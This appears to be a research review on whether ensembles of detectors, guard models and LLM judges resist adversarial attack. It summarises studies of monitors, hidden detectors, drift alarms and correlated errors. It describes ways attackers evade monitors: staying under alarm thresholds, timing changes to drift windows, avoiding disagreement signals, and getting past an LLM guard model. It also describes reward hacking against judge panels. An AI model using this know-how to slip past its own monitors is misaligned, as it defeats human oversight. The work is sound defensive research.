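The extra safeguards also made the system refuse far more harmless requests. The full stack refused 83% of a set of harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones, compared with 26% for the guard model alone and 8% for the unprotected model. It also refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests.

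The guard model's strength depended on the attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed used a second search method with a thirtieth of the budget, 19% of attempts got past it, up from 3%. Diversity could still help somewhat, since another safeguard might stop what the guard model misses, but none of the other six did much against the first attack. The tests used small models released in 2023, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

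### Starting from members that are already robust

Supporters of ensembles reply that the broken defences relied on diversity alone. Plain networks fail against very small changes to their inputs, so their errors overlap almost everywhere. Adversarial training makes each member harder to fool, and diversity might then add further robustness.

Recent methods directly target the overlap in members' weaknesses. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) trains an ensemble on examples designed to fool every member as well as the ensemble as a whole. Attacks fooled all the members at once less often than after ordinary adversarial training. *Learning from Peers* (2025) gives more weight in training to images on which a member's peers disagree, and also reports better robustness.

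This reply still holds after re-evaluation, but the gain from diversity is small. In CIFAR-10 tests by Guo and colleagues, plain ADP failed completely, adversarial training provided most of the protection, and AdvEOAP's diversity reward added little.

A single network can be about as robust as AdvEOAP's eight. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists 49.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for one network trained with a 2025 method, at a perturbation limit of 0.031. AdvEOAP's eight networks kept 47.9% at 0.03. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different networks, and neither figure is a record, but it gives an operator little reason to run eight networks for robustness alone. Plain networks combined for diversity still have robust accuracies between zero and about 11% in the white-box tests at this limit.

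### Proving that no attack exists

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change to a given input smaller than a stated size, called the certified radius, can alter the answer. Because the proof covers every such change, new or stronger attacks cannot invalidate it.

Certified radii for individual members also give a certified radius for their majority vote. Suppose three members classify an input correctly, with certified radii of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The attacker needs to fool two of them, and any change smaller than 0.3 leaves the second and third members correct. The ensemble therefore has a certified radius of at least 0.3.

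This simple method ignores diversity, because it doesn't check whether one change can fool both members at once. In the linear case, two members with margin m each have a certified radius of m. If their gradients are at right angles, fooling both takes a change of size 1.41m. A proof about the pair can therefore guarantee a larger radius than separate proofs do, and the increase comes from diversity.

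Such joint proofs are harder to obtain for deep networks. A common approach is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a vote over the predictions, giving a guarantee that holds with high probability. *CEAR* (2026) combines certification with training that makes attacks transfer less between members, and reports larger certified radii than earlier ensembles. Combining the members with outlier-resistant averaging gave higher certified accuracy for small changes to the input and confident predictions, while fixed weights worked better for larger changes.

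Certification has the firmest support of the replies, but its guarantee covers only attacks that make the kind of change named in the proof and stay within the certified radius. A limit on pixel changes has no obvious equivalent for a rewritten email or a program that does the same thing with different instructions.

### Attackers who can only send queries

Real attackers often lack white-box knowledge, so an ensemble that fails the worst-case test might still be useful. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested this with an attacker who had the original training images but could not see inside the defence. The attacker had the system label the images, trained a substitute model on those labels, and attacked the system with inputs built to fool the substitute.

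The study included ADP, the code-based ensemble and a third ensemble called BUZz. Each member of BUZz alters the image in its own fixed, secret way before classifying it. If the members disagree, the system flags the image as an attack. The table gives results for the attack that worked best against an undefended network:

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images | Attacks stopped, CIFAR-10 | Attacks stopped, Fashion-MNIST |
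|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| ADP | 94.3% | 14.7% | 10.4% |
| Error-correcting codes | 89.1% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| BUZz, two members | 85.1% | 75.2% | 73.1% |
| BUZz, eight members | 75.7% | 92.6% | 92.0% |

ADP did worse than no defence on CIFAR-10, even though attacks transfer less between its members. The substitute model learned to imitate the ensemble's combined outputs, and attacks built against the substitute could still fool the ensemble as a whole.

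BUZz was far more effective. Mahmood and colleagues suggest this is partly because the attacker gets no ordinary label for an image the system flags, and so has less material for training the substitute. But requiring unanimity lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by 17 percentage points, which would mean many false alarms in a screening system.

The protection also depends partly on keeping the alterations secret. The attack on the specialists shows that an attacker who knows all the members can sometimes make them agree on the wrong answer. The reply about limited attackers therefore holds for some ensembles, but with major drawbacks and only while the alterations stay secret. ADP and the code-based ensemble don't support it, because they gave little or no protection even against this weaker attacker.

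### Making attacks more expensive

The remaining reply is that a breakable defence is still useful if it makes attacks unprofitable. A 60% larger change, as with the three detectors, hardly matters in an image if nobody can see it. The same increase could matter much more in malware, where it might stop the program from working, or in spam, where it might spoil the sales message.

Measuring the effort needed to beat a defence requires an attacker who adapts, because a defence can look hard to beat when the one fixed method used to test it suits it badly. *CARE* (2024), a platform for testing ensembles in security applications, lets the simulated attacker combine several attack methods and adjust their weights to suit the classifier under attack. It also uses these adaptive attacks to train more robust classifiers.

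Even when the extra work for an attacker is measured correctly, it has to be compared with what the attacker gains. If an ensemble doubles the work of finding an evasive malware file, and the attacker sends that file to 10,000 victims, the extra work per victim is negligible. But an attacker who has to craft each fraudulent transaction separately does twice the work every time. Diversity is therefore more likely to deter attackers who can't reuse a successful attack. A defender can limit reuse by detecting the first successful attack quickly and changing the system.

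## The view that diversity pays off after the attack has begun

Sethi and Kantardzic expect attackers to get past any deployed detector eventually. They therefore judge a defence by whether the operator can notice the attack and whether retraining can then stop it. Both depend on how closely the successful attacks resemble legitimate traffic, which tests of robust accuracy don't measure. If the attacks still differ from legitimate traffic on some feature the system records, a monitor can detect the difference and a retrained detector can use it. On this view, a second detector may be more useful for monitoring the deployed one than for voting alongside it.

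### Why a strict detector can be hard to repair

Sethi and colleagues illustrate the problem with cases that have two yes-or-no features. Legitimate cases have the values (1, 1) and known harmful cases have (0, 0). If the detector accepts any case with at least one 1, an attacker can get through with (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If the attacker uses (1, 0), the operator can retrain the detector to require a 1 in the second place, which stops the attack and still lets legitimate cases through. But an attack with (1, 1) is identical to a legitimate case, so no retraining on these two features can stop it. Sethi and colleagues call this data nullification, a term they take from *Approaches to adversarial drift* by Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013).

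A stricter detector that accepts only (1, 1) is harder to get past, but an attacker who succeeds has found the one attack that retraining can't stop. The same trade-off appears with more features. The table below applies Sethi and colleagues' formulas to five features, which allow 32 inputs. Legitimate cases have all five features at 1, known harmful cases have all five at 0, and the attacker tries inputs at random.

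| Detector | What it accepts | Chance that a random input passes | Chance that an input that passed is identical to a legitimate case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Only inputs with all five features at 1 | 1/32 | 1 |
| Single feature | Inputs with one chosen feature at 1 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Majority vote | Inputs with at least three features at 1 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Loose | Everything except the known harmful case | 31/32 | 1/31 |

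With N features, a random input passes the strict detector with probability 1/2ᴺ, and every input that passes is identical to a legitimate case. When N is odd, a random input passes the majority vote with probability 1/2, and a fraction 1/2ᴺ⁻¹ of the inputs that pass are identical to a legitimate case. A detector that checks a single feature has the same figures, so voting gives no extra protection against an attacker who only needs an input to pass. Choosing a member at random for each input gives results between those of the strict detector and the majority vote. With six features and members that each require three of them to be 1, a random input passes one time in eight, and one in eight of the inputs that pass is identical to a legitimate case.

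The case against strictness is weaker than the last column suggests. Multiplying the two chances gives 1/32 in every row, so a random input is equally likely to be an exact copy of a legitimate case whichever detector is used. The strict detector blocks everything else, including 15 inputs that would get past the majority vote and that retraining could later stop. It does worse only against an attacker who keeps trying until something works. That attacker always ends up with an attack that retraining can't stop, but needs 32 random attempts on average, compared with two against the majority vote. The example also assumes that an attack can match a legitimate case on every feature and still do harm.

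Sethi and colleagues compared strict and ordinary detectors on two synthetic datasets and one of mouse movements. The strict detector learned the outline of the legitimate cases and rejected anything outside it. This reduced the share of attack inputs that got through by 46 percentage points on average, but those that did get through were more like legitimate cases, which makes the detector harder to repair. Many operators would accept a harder repair for the result on the synthetic data with ten features, where the strict detector let through 4% of attack inputs and the ordinary one 99%. On mouse movements, the strict detector let through 88% and the ordinary one 99%, so strictness helped little. Strict detectors were too inaccurate on the other datasets to be worth testing.

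### Disagreement as an alarm

An attack that imitates legitimate cases on only some features should fool only the ensemble members that rely on those features. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, used the resulting disagreement as a warning of possible attack. Their system labels a file malicious if more than 75% of members vote that way and benign if fewer than 25% do. It labels anything in between "uncertain" and sends it to an analyst or a more resource-intensive test.

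They tried this on PDFrate, a detector that classifies PDF documents with a large collection of decision trees. On about 100,000 documents from a real network, it labelled 1.6% of the benign ones uncertain after training on a small public dataset, and 0.5% after training on a larger one. It labelled none of the 273 malicious documents benign.

The next test used documents built to evade PDFrate. When the attacker knew the features, the training data and the algorithm, 95 of 100 malicious documents would have passed an ordinary majority vote. The uncertain label caught 62 of those, and the other 33 passed as benign. When the attacker didn't know the training data or the algorithm, 10 or fewer passed.

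Disagreement also helped flag unfamiliar kinds of malware. Smutz and Stavrou left one family of Android malware at a time out of the training data and tested the detector on it. On average, the ensemble labelled 75% of each family uncertain and another 8% malicious, while a single linear classifier caught 51%. But the ensemble also flagged about 5% of legitimate apps, compared with 1% for the single classifier, so some of the gain came from flagging more apps overall.

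The benefit depended on how the members differed. In an ensemble of 100 support vector machines, giving each member different training examples didn't help, and the ensemble confidently accepted every attack document. The random subspace method, also called feature bagging, worked much better. When each member used a random 10% of the features, the ensemble flagged 99 of 100 documents in one attack and 92 in another. With 12.5% of the features per member, those figures fell to 5 and 1. With 7.5%, the ensemble flagged every attack document but correctly accepted only 41 of 100 legitimate ones. An operator would have trouble finding the right setting without examples of the future attack.

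Disagreement can't reveal an attack that affects none of the features. In a different set of attacks, the attacker started from a benign PDF and added malicious content with as few changes as possible. Two thirds of these documents passed as benign when PDFrate was trained on the small dataset. Training on the larger dataset stopped most of them, but 81% still passed when they contained a complete malicious PDF inside a compressed section that PDFrate didn't unpack, because every tree relied on the same incomplete description of the file.

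### Attackers who avoid disagreement

The attackers in those tests weren't trying to avoid the uncertain label. Sethi and colleagues simulated attackers who were, averaging over 30 runs on five datasets: phishing websites, mouse movements, two pairs of handwritten digits and a synthetic problem. The defender used feature bagging with 50 linear support vector machines, each trained on half the features. The attacker saw only whether the system accepted or rejected an input.

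At least 92% of attack inputs got past the ensemble on every dataset, and the average differed by only about one percentage point from the average for a single linear classifier. Biggio and colleagues did find that ensembles can make a spam filter harder to evade, but they counted how many features a spammer must change in a particular email. The attackers here had no particular message to deliver and could use any input that passed. Feature bagging may still slow down an attacker who has to sell something by email or keep malware working.

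The table gives the share of successful attack inputs on which an ensemble trained on all the features disagreed. Disagreement means a vote share between 25% and 75%, the range that Smutz and Stavrou used. "Selective" attackers kept only the inputs they were most confident about. In the last column, the deployed detector used only half the features.

| Dataset | Ordinary attackers | Selective attackers | Selective attackers, half the features withheld |
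|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 28% | 1% | 17% |
| Mouse movements | 19% | 0.2% | 8% |
| Phishing websites | 62% | 19% | 56% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 73% | 22% | 65% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 66% | 16% | 52% |

Being selective cut the share of successful attacks that caused disagreement by 38 percentage points on average. On the synthetic data and mouse movements, it left almost nothing for an alarm to detect. On the other three datasets, 16% to 22% of successful attacks still caused disagreement, which might be enough for an alarm if legitimate traffic rarely caused any.

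Randomising the answers gave only temporary protection. When the ensemble accepted or rejected each input with a probability that matched the members' votes, attackers' success fell by 22.9% on average. Attackers who repeated their queries could tell which answers were consistent, and their success rose by 16.7%, leaving it only 5.1% lower than against the same ensemble without randomisation.

Sethi and colleagues conclude that an ensemble reveals too much when all its members help to answer queries, because a patient attacker can work out how every feature affects the result. They suggest withholding some useful features from the deployed detector. This restored much of the disagreement (last column), but it did not make evasion harder, since about 99% of attack inputs still got through. It also reduced accuracy before the attack by up to 4.6 percentage points.

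### Keeping one detector hidden

Sethi and Kantardzic turned this idea into a complete system called Predict-Detect. It works as follows:

1. The system ranks the features by how well each separates harmful from legitimate cases, then deals them alternately into two sets, so that both sets contain useful features.
2. It trains one model on each set. Each model receives whole cases, but with the other model's features replaced by a fixed value.
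3. One model answers all users, including attackers. The other stays hidden and never affects an answer.
4. The system tracks how often the two models disagree. This needs no labels.
5. If disagreement moves too far from its usual level, the system asks analysts to label a batch of recent cases.
6. If the labels confirm that accuracy has fallen, the system retrains both models on the batch. If not, it treats the alarm as false and carries on.

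An attacker can learn to satisfy the visible model by probing it, but no amount of probing shows which values would satisfy the hidden one. The models should therefore disagree more often once the attack begins. To track this, let dₜ be 1 if they disagree on case t and 0 if they agree. The system keeps a running average,

Pₜ = λPₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)dₜ, with λ = (N − 1)/N

where a larger N gives older cases more influence. It raises the alarm when Pₜ differs from its usual level by more than a chosen number of standard deviations, normally three. Cross-validation on the training data supplies the usual level and the standard deviation.

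Suppose the models usually disagree on 5% of cases, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so the alarm goes off at 8%. An attack then starts and makes up half the traffic, and the models disagree on half of the attack cases. The true rate of disagreement jumps to 27.5%. With N set to 1,000, the running average passes 8% after about 140 cases.

### Results over five attacks

Sethi and Kantardzic tested the system on the five-cycle streams described earlier. They compared it with a monitor that tracks disagreement among the members of the visible ensemble, taken from their earlier paper, *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017). The table shows their results averaged over the four datasets.

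| System | Accuracy over the whole stream | Share of cases labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 53.4% | 0% |
| Monitoring the visible ensemble | 61.3% | 1% |
| Predict-Detect, same features hidden throughout | 92.2% | 6% |
| Predict-Detect, features divided again after each attack | 93.9% | 5% |
| Every label available immediately | 95.8% | 100% |

The better version of Predict-Detect came within 1.9 percentage points of the system that had every label, while the system that monitored the visible ensemble fell 34.5 points short. That system missed all five attacks on two of the datasets and raised only two alarms on each of the others.

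Dividing the features again after each attack produces better models, but it lets attackers probe some features that were previously hidden. The gap was 1.9 points with this method and 3.6 points when the same features stayed hidden. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend keeping the original division as long as it gives accurate models, because an attacker might combine what it learned in several cycles, though they did not simulate such an attacker.

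The 5% labelling rate mostly reflects how often the attacks came. Each alarm required 1,000 labels, and the stream of 100,000 cases contained five attacks. With ten times as many attacks in the same stream, the operator would have to label half of it.

The comparison with the visible monitor is also less fair than it looks. The simulated attackers evaded the signal that monitor tracked by discarding inputs on which a similar ensemble would probably disagree, and they did nothing comparable against the hidden model. The 34.5-point shortfall therefore shows that attackers can defeat a visible monitor, but not how well a hidden one would perform against attackers who expect it.

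### Choosing which cases to label

The same disagreement can help analysts decide which cases to examine after an alarm. In a second experiment, Sethi and Kantardzic spent up to half the labelling budget on cases where the visible and hidden models disagreed, and the rest on randomly chosen cases where the models agreed.

Choosing which cases to label by disagreement helped most when attacks were rare and labels scarce. On a synthetic stream where 5% of cases were harmful, analysts could label 25 of the 500 cases collected after an alarm. Random choice gave them about one harmful case to retrain on, while choosing by disagreement gave them 12. F1 over the whole stream was 0.66 with random choice and 0.84 with disagreement. Some of that difference may be chance, since F1 differed by 0.05 between the two methods even when analysts labelled all 500 cases and the choice couldn't matter. When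 half the cases were harmful and analysts labelled a tenth of the batch, random choice did slightly better, with an F1 of 0.92 against 0.89.

Smutz and Stavrou found a similar saving on real PDF documents. Of 10,000 new documents, PDFrate labelled 200 uncertain or malicious. Retraining with only those 200 raised the share of legitimate documents that it confidently accepted from 98.3% to 99.8%, as much as retraining with all 10,000. Adding 2,500 randomly chosen documents raised it to 99.6%. But PDFrate was adapting to one network's ordinary traffic, and no attacker was trying to stay out of the uncertain range. This method never sends analysts the cases that fool every member, so an operator also needs another way to choose cases to check.

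### How far the hidden detector can be trusted

Sethi and Kantardzic designed both the attacks and the defence, and other researchers do not appear to have repeated the experiment. The datasets were small, from 500 to 11,055 cases, so the streams of 100,000 reused the same legitimate cases many times. This probably kept disagreement among the models unusually steady between attacks. In real traffic, drift that no attacker caused would also make the models disagree, so the operator would need more labels. Labels in the experiment were always correct and available on request, whereas in fraud detection they can take weeks.

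Even an attacker who can't probe the hidden model will sometimes evade it. In the first study, Sethi and colleagues trained a separate model on the withheld features and tested it on attacks against the deployed detector. Between 32% and 67% of the attack inputs evaded the hidden model too, depending on the dataset. One likely reason is that the attacker starts from an input the system accepts, which already has legitimate-looking values on the withheld features.

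Sethi and Kantardzic argue that their design respects Kerckhoffs's principle, because attackers may know every feature and are misled only about which ones matter. But an attacker who knows the design includes a hidden model can assume that every feature matters and imitate legitimate cases as completely as possible. In the two-feature example, the attacker would submit (1, 1) whichever feature the visible model uses. A spammer has plenty of ordinary email to copy, although the spam still has to carry its message.

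Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested something close to this in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. Their attacker couldn't see inside the malware classifier or the drift detector behind it, but had a tenth of the training data and built substitutes for both. Analysts inspected the 500 files the drift detector ranked most unusual, out of about 6,200 in one month of Windows software. An attack succeeded only if the file got past the classifier and stayed out of those 500.

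Yang and colleagues found that fooling the classifier could conflict with evading the drift detector. Larger changes to a file were generally better at fooling the classifier, but they could also make the file easier to detect as drift. The detector CADE measures how far a file lies from the centre of each known class, and large changes could move a file far enough away to be flagged. Another detector, Transcendent, uses the distance from the boundary between malicious and legitimate files. A file far from that boundary can appear to belong clearly to its class, so large changes that CADE flagged could escape Transcendent. This suggests that an operator could gain from running monitors of different designs, although Yang and colleagues tested the two separately. They knew of no earlier attacks on drift detectors for malware.

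Attackers can also stay below the alarm threshold by sending less traffic. In the worked example, the alarm goes off when disagreement reaches 8%. If the models disagree on half of the attack cases, an attacker who supplies less than about 7% of the traffic will not normally trigger it. Sethi and Kantardzic halved the threshold to 1.5 standard deviations for streams with rare attacks, which in this example would lower the limit to about 3% but cause more false alarms. Many kinds of fraud are rarer still, and for these it may be more useful to look at the individual cases on which the models disagree than to wait for average disagreement to rise.

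An attacker can also use timing to evade a drift monitor. Many monitors compare recent data with data from an earlier period, or window. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) proved in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that a monitor comparing two consecutive windows of equal length will miss any change that repeats at exactly that interval, because both windows then contain the same mixture of data. In their simulations, a monitor with windows of 100 cases missed a pattern that repeated every 100 cases, but a monitor that compared new cases with all earlier ones detected it. They also showed that a change can escape a combination of monitors only if it escapes each one, so monitors with different windows leave fewer patterns for an attacker to use.

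An attacker might instead try to set off the alarm. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how attackers can inject false data that look like drift and make a system retrain when it shouldn't. Predict-Detect is partly protected because it retrains only after labels confirm a fall in accuracy. But each alarm requires 1,000 labels, so repeated false alarms could use up the analysts' time before the real attack.

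Finally, the design needs two non-overlapping sets of features that each give an accurate model. Sethi and Kantardzic checked this on five security datasets by splitting the features in two and recording the accuracy of the weaker half. On SpamAssassin emails it was 96.7%, against 97.5% with all the features, and even a ten-way split lowered accuracy by less than 10 points. On phishing websites the weaker half reached 92.1%, against 96.3% with all the features, which roughly doubles the error rate. The data contained no new attack, so these results don't establish that the halves fail separately. If features in the two sets are closely related, an attacker who changes the visible ones may also change the hidden ones. Sethi and Kantardzic say that correlated features may call for more sophisticated ways of splitting, but they did not test any.

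## Whether different models fail on the same cases

A hidden detector adds little if it misses the same attacks as the visible one, and a majority vote adds little if most members miss the same attacks. The calculation in which voting cut the miss rate from 10% to 2.8% assumed that members miss attacks independently. Software engineers once made the same assumption about failures in different programs, and much of the doubt about it comes from an experiment in the 1980s.

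### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and takes a majority vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more random tests.

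Of the 27 versions, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced fewer than 130 such cases. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Versions from both universities shared faults. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may remove faults unique to one version more easily than shared ones. They concluded only that voting may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independent failures.

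Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done (*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*). A recent repeat gives better reason to trust the result. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of the million further tests, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently.

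Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad version, which failed 10,469 tests and accounted for more than half of all single-version failures. The worst group of three failed 419 tests, which is also the number of joint failures within each of the three programming languages used, so voting probably did not fix a shared set of hard cases.

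### From correlation to effective votes

The pairwise error correlation, r, measures how far two members err on the same cases. If they are wrong on shares p₁ and p₂ of cases, and both wrong on a share p₁₂, then

r = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation between two models' errors, r, is 0 when they share errors as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they err on exactly the same cases. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks will get past both. If 5% get past both, half of each detector's misses are shared, and r is (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.10 × 0.90), or about 0.44.

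This correlation limits what averaging can do. Suppose each of n members has errors with variance σ², and every pair has correlation r. The average of their errors then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, compared with σ²/n if the members were independent. The effective number of votes is the number of independent members that would give the same variance:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.44, nine members are equivalent to 9/4.52, or about two, independent votes. Adding more members can't raise this number above 1/r, which is about 2.3 here. The formula doesn't include the members' accuracy, so a panel worth two votes may or may not beat its best member.

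### Language models as judges and classifiers

Operators increasingly use language models to judge other systems' outputs, often in panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three language tasks of 1,000 items each. In two tasks, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they picked the better of two explanations. The correct label was the majority answer of 100 human annotators.

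| Task | Average r | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | about 94% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | about 92% |
| Choice of explanation | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | about 96% |

On the first set, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when unanimous, the judges were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. In a further test, in which the judges chose the better of two responses, the panel had 2.0 effective votes, which corresponds to r of about 0.44.

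Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because the human annotators often disagreed with each other. The same problem arises in screening for unsafe content, where what counts as harmful is partly a matter of judgment.

Larger panels do little better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes among 32 judges on the same kinds of task. But a panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling online shopping data, 21 judge configurations had about 2.6 effective votes, and the panel still beat every individual judge.

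The broadest evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 350 language models. It used two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. It also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given about 13% and 33%.

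Models agreed on more of their shared errors if they had the same developer or base architecture. In the first collection, a common developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement and a common architecture with 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more. The regression fitted to the second collection predicts that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on 13.5 points more of their shared errors than two average models. In that collection, a common developer added only 2.2 points.

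Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't apply directly to detectors that output only "harmful" or "legitimate", because two such detectors always give the same answer when both are wrong. The important quantity for these detectors is how often both are wrong, which can fall as models improve even if the correlation between their errors, r, rises. Two detectors with 20% error rates and r = 0.3 are both wrong on 8.8% of cases. If their error rates halve and r rises to 0.5, they are both wrong on 5.5%.

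### Why a vote can lose to its best member

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each. A majority vote got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively have the answers but that correlated errors keep a vote from recovering them.

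The 98.4% is weak evidence of collective knowledge, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. Correlated errors only partly explain why the vote lost. The models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and an equally weighted vote lets weak models outvote strong ones. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and was nearly 10 percentage points more accurate than the average one, so an operator who can't tell in advance which model is best might reasonably prefer it.

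Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, separated the effect of unequal quality from that of correlation. Across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, voting was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a harder set of questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier set. Chen then compared a mixed group of similarly accurate models with repeated answers from the best model. The mixed group had a lower correlation (r = 0.42, against 0.80) and was 2.7 points more accurate on average. Lower correlation therefore helped slightly when the members were about equally good.

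### What averaging leaves behind

A vote or an average faces a harder test when somebody is searching for inputs that score well. In reward hacking, a system under training or selection raises its score by exploiting a judge's mistakes instead of doing better work. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed how far an ensemble of judges prevents this. In the simplest version of their model, judge j's error on a response is

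eⱼ = c + uⱼ

where c is an error that all the judges share and uⱼ is peculiar to judge j. If the parts are independent, averaging J judges leaves an error with variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

More judges shrink the second term and leave the first alone.

Suppose the system produces K candidate responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. A candidate can score highly because it is good or because the judges overrate it. The judges' individual errors largely cancel in the average, so the remaining overrating comes mostly from c, and a larger K makes it more likely that some candidate has a large c. Afrin and Shihab proved that, under certain conditions on the errors, the chosen response is overrated on average by at most √(2v log K), where v measures the spread of the averaged error. If the errors are normally distributed, v is the variance of the averaged error.

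For example, suppose each judge's error has variance 1 and half of that variance is shared, so r = 0.5. With 32 candidates, the limit is 2.63 for one judge and 2.08 for the average of four, and it approaches 1.86 as more judges are added. With 1,000 candidates, the limit for four judges rises to 2.94, which is higher than the limit for one judge with 32 candidates. The true overstatement may be well below these limits, but they show how searching more candidates can offset the benefit of adding judges. A fraudster who tries many variants of a transaction and sends the one with the lowest suspicion score is doing the same kind of search.

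Disagreement between judges can't reveal a shared error c, because c raises or lowers every score equally. If five judges all give a response 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five judges overrate it by 3. Afrin and Shihab proved that the judges' scores alone can't distinguish these cases without further assumptions, so an operator needs an outside check, such as human review or a test with a known answer. The disagreement alarms in the previous section have the same weakness.

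In Afrin and Shihab's test on school mathematics problems, five judges chose among up to 32 answers from a small model. Using the average of all five judges' scores led to a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge typically did, and the average overstated the chosen answer's quality less. No more elaborate way of combining the scores did detectably better. The small model solved only 3% of the problems, which made differences hard to detect.

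### Equal correlation, different joint failures

Under the any-alarm rule, an attack succeeds only if every member misses it. Chen points out that with three or more members, pairwise correlation can't determine how often they all miss. The table compares two invented panels of three detectors, each tested on 1,000 attacks.

| Attacks missed | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| By each member | 100 | 100 |
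| By each pair of members | 50 | 50 |
| By all three | 50 | 0 |
| Under the any-alarm rule | 50 | 0 |
| Under a majority vote | 50 | 150 |

In panel A, all three members miss the same 50 attacks, and each misses another 50 that the other two catch. In panel B, each pair misses a different 50 attacks, which the third member catches. Every pair in both panels has r = 0.44, so both panels have 1.6 effective votes. Panel B stops every attack under the any-alarm rule, but under a majority vote it misses 150, more than the 100 that each member misses alone. An attacker who finds one of the 50 attacks that all of panel A's members miss gets through under either rule.

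Real models resemble panel A more than their correlations suggest. Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems with free-form answers, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between models predicted that they would all fail on 2.1% of the problems, and one fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted 2.3%.

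The task format also affects how many questions all the models get wrong. Each of 79 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one model, but when Chen removed the options, all the models failed on 10 of them. Lucky guesses had probably hidden some joint failures, as they may have done in the legal benchmark. However, the free-form answers were graded by a panel of five language models, which might share errors.

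Chen recommends measuring joint failure directly by running every member on the same labelled set and counting the cases they all miss. No vote or other rule that picks one of the members' answers can be right on those cases. The count is often small and therefore uncertain (the 95% interval for the 5.2% is 3.0% to 8.1%). Testing on past attacks also can't show how many common misses an attacker could still find, because that depends on how similarly the members respond to deliberate changes, as in the earlier calculation of the effort needed to fool several members.

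### What lowers the correlation

Ensemble members that all rely on the same faulty source of information tend to fail together, however different they are otherwise. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) measured this for groups of three AI reviewers deciding by a two-thirds majority, using 450 unsafe tasks for each kind of fault. The group's failure rate rose from 0.4% to 99.6% when the reviewers shared a faulty observation, from 0.7% to 96.7% when they shared a fault in document retrieval, and from 0.2% to 82.2% when they shared a fault in computation.

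Giving members separate sources should prevent such failures. *JuryProbe* (2026) takes a similar approach, checking a factual claim against outside evidence when a panel of judges accepts it but the risk of a shared mistake is high. The PDF detectors described earlier offer more direct support for using different inputs, since varying the features exposed attacks that varying the training examples did not. But many of the attacks that Sethi and colleagues simulated also evaded the hidden model, so separate features do not always prevent shared failures.

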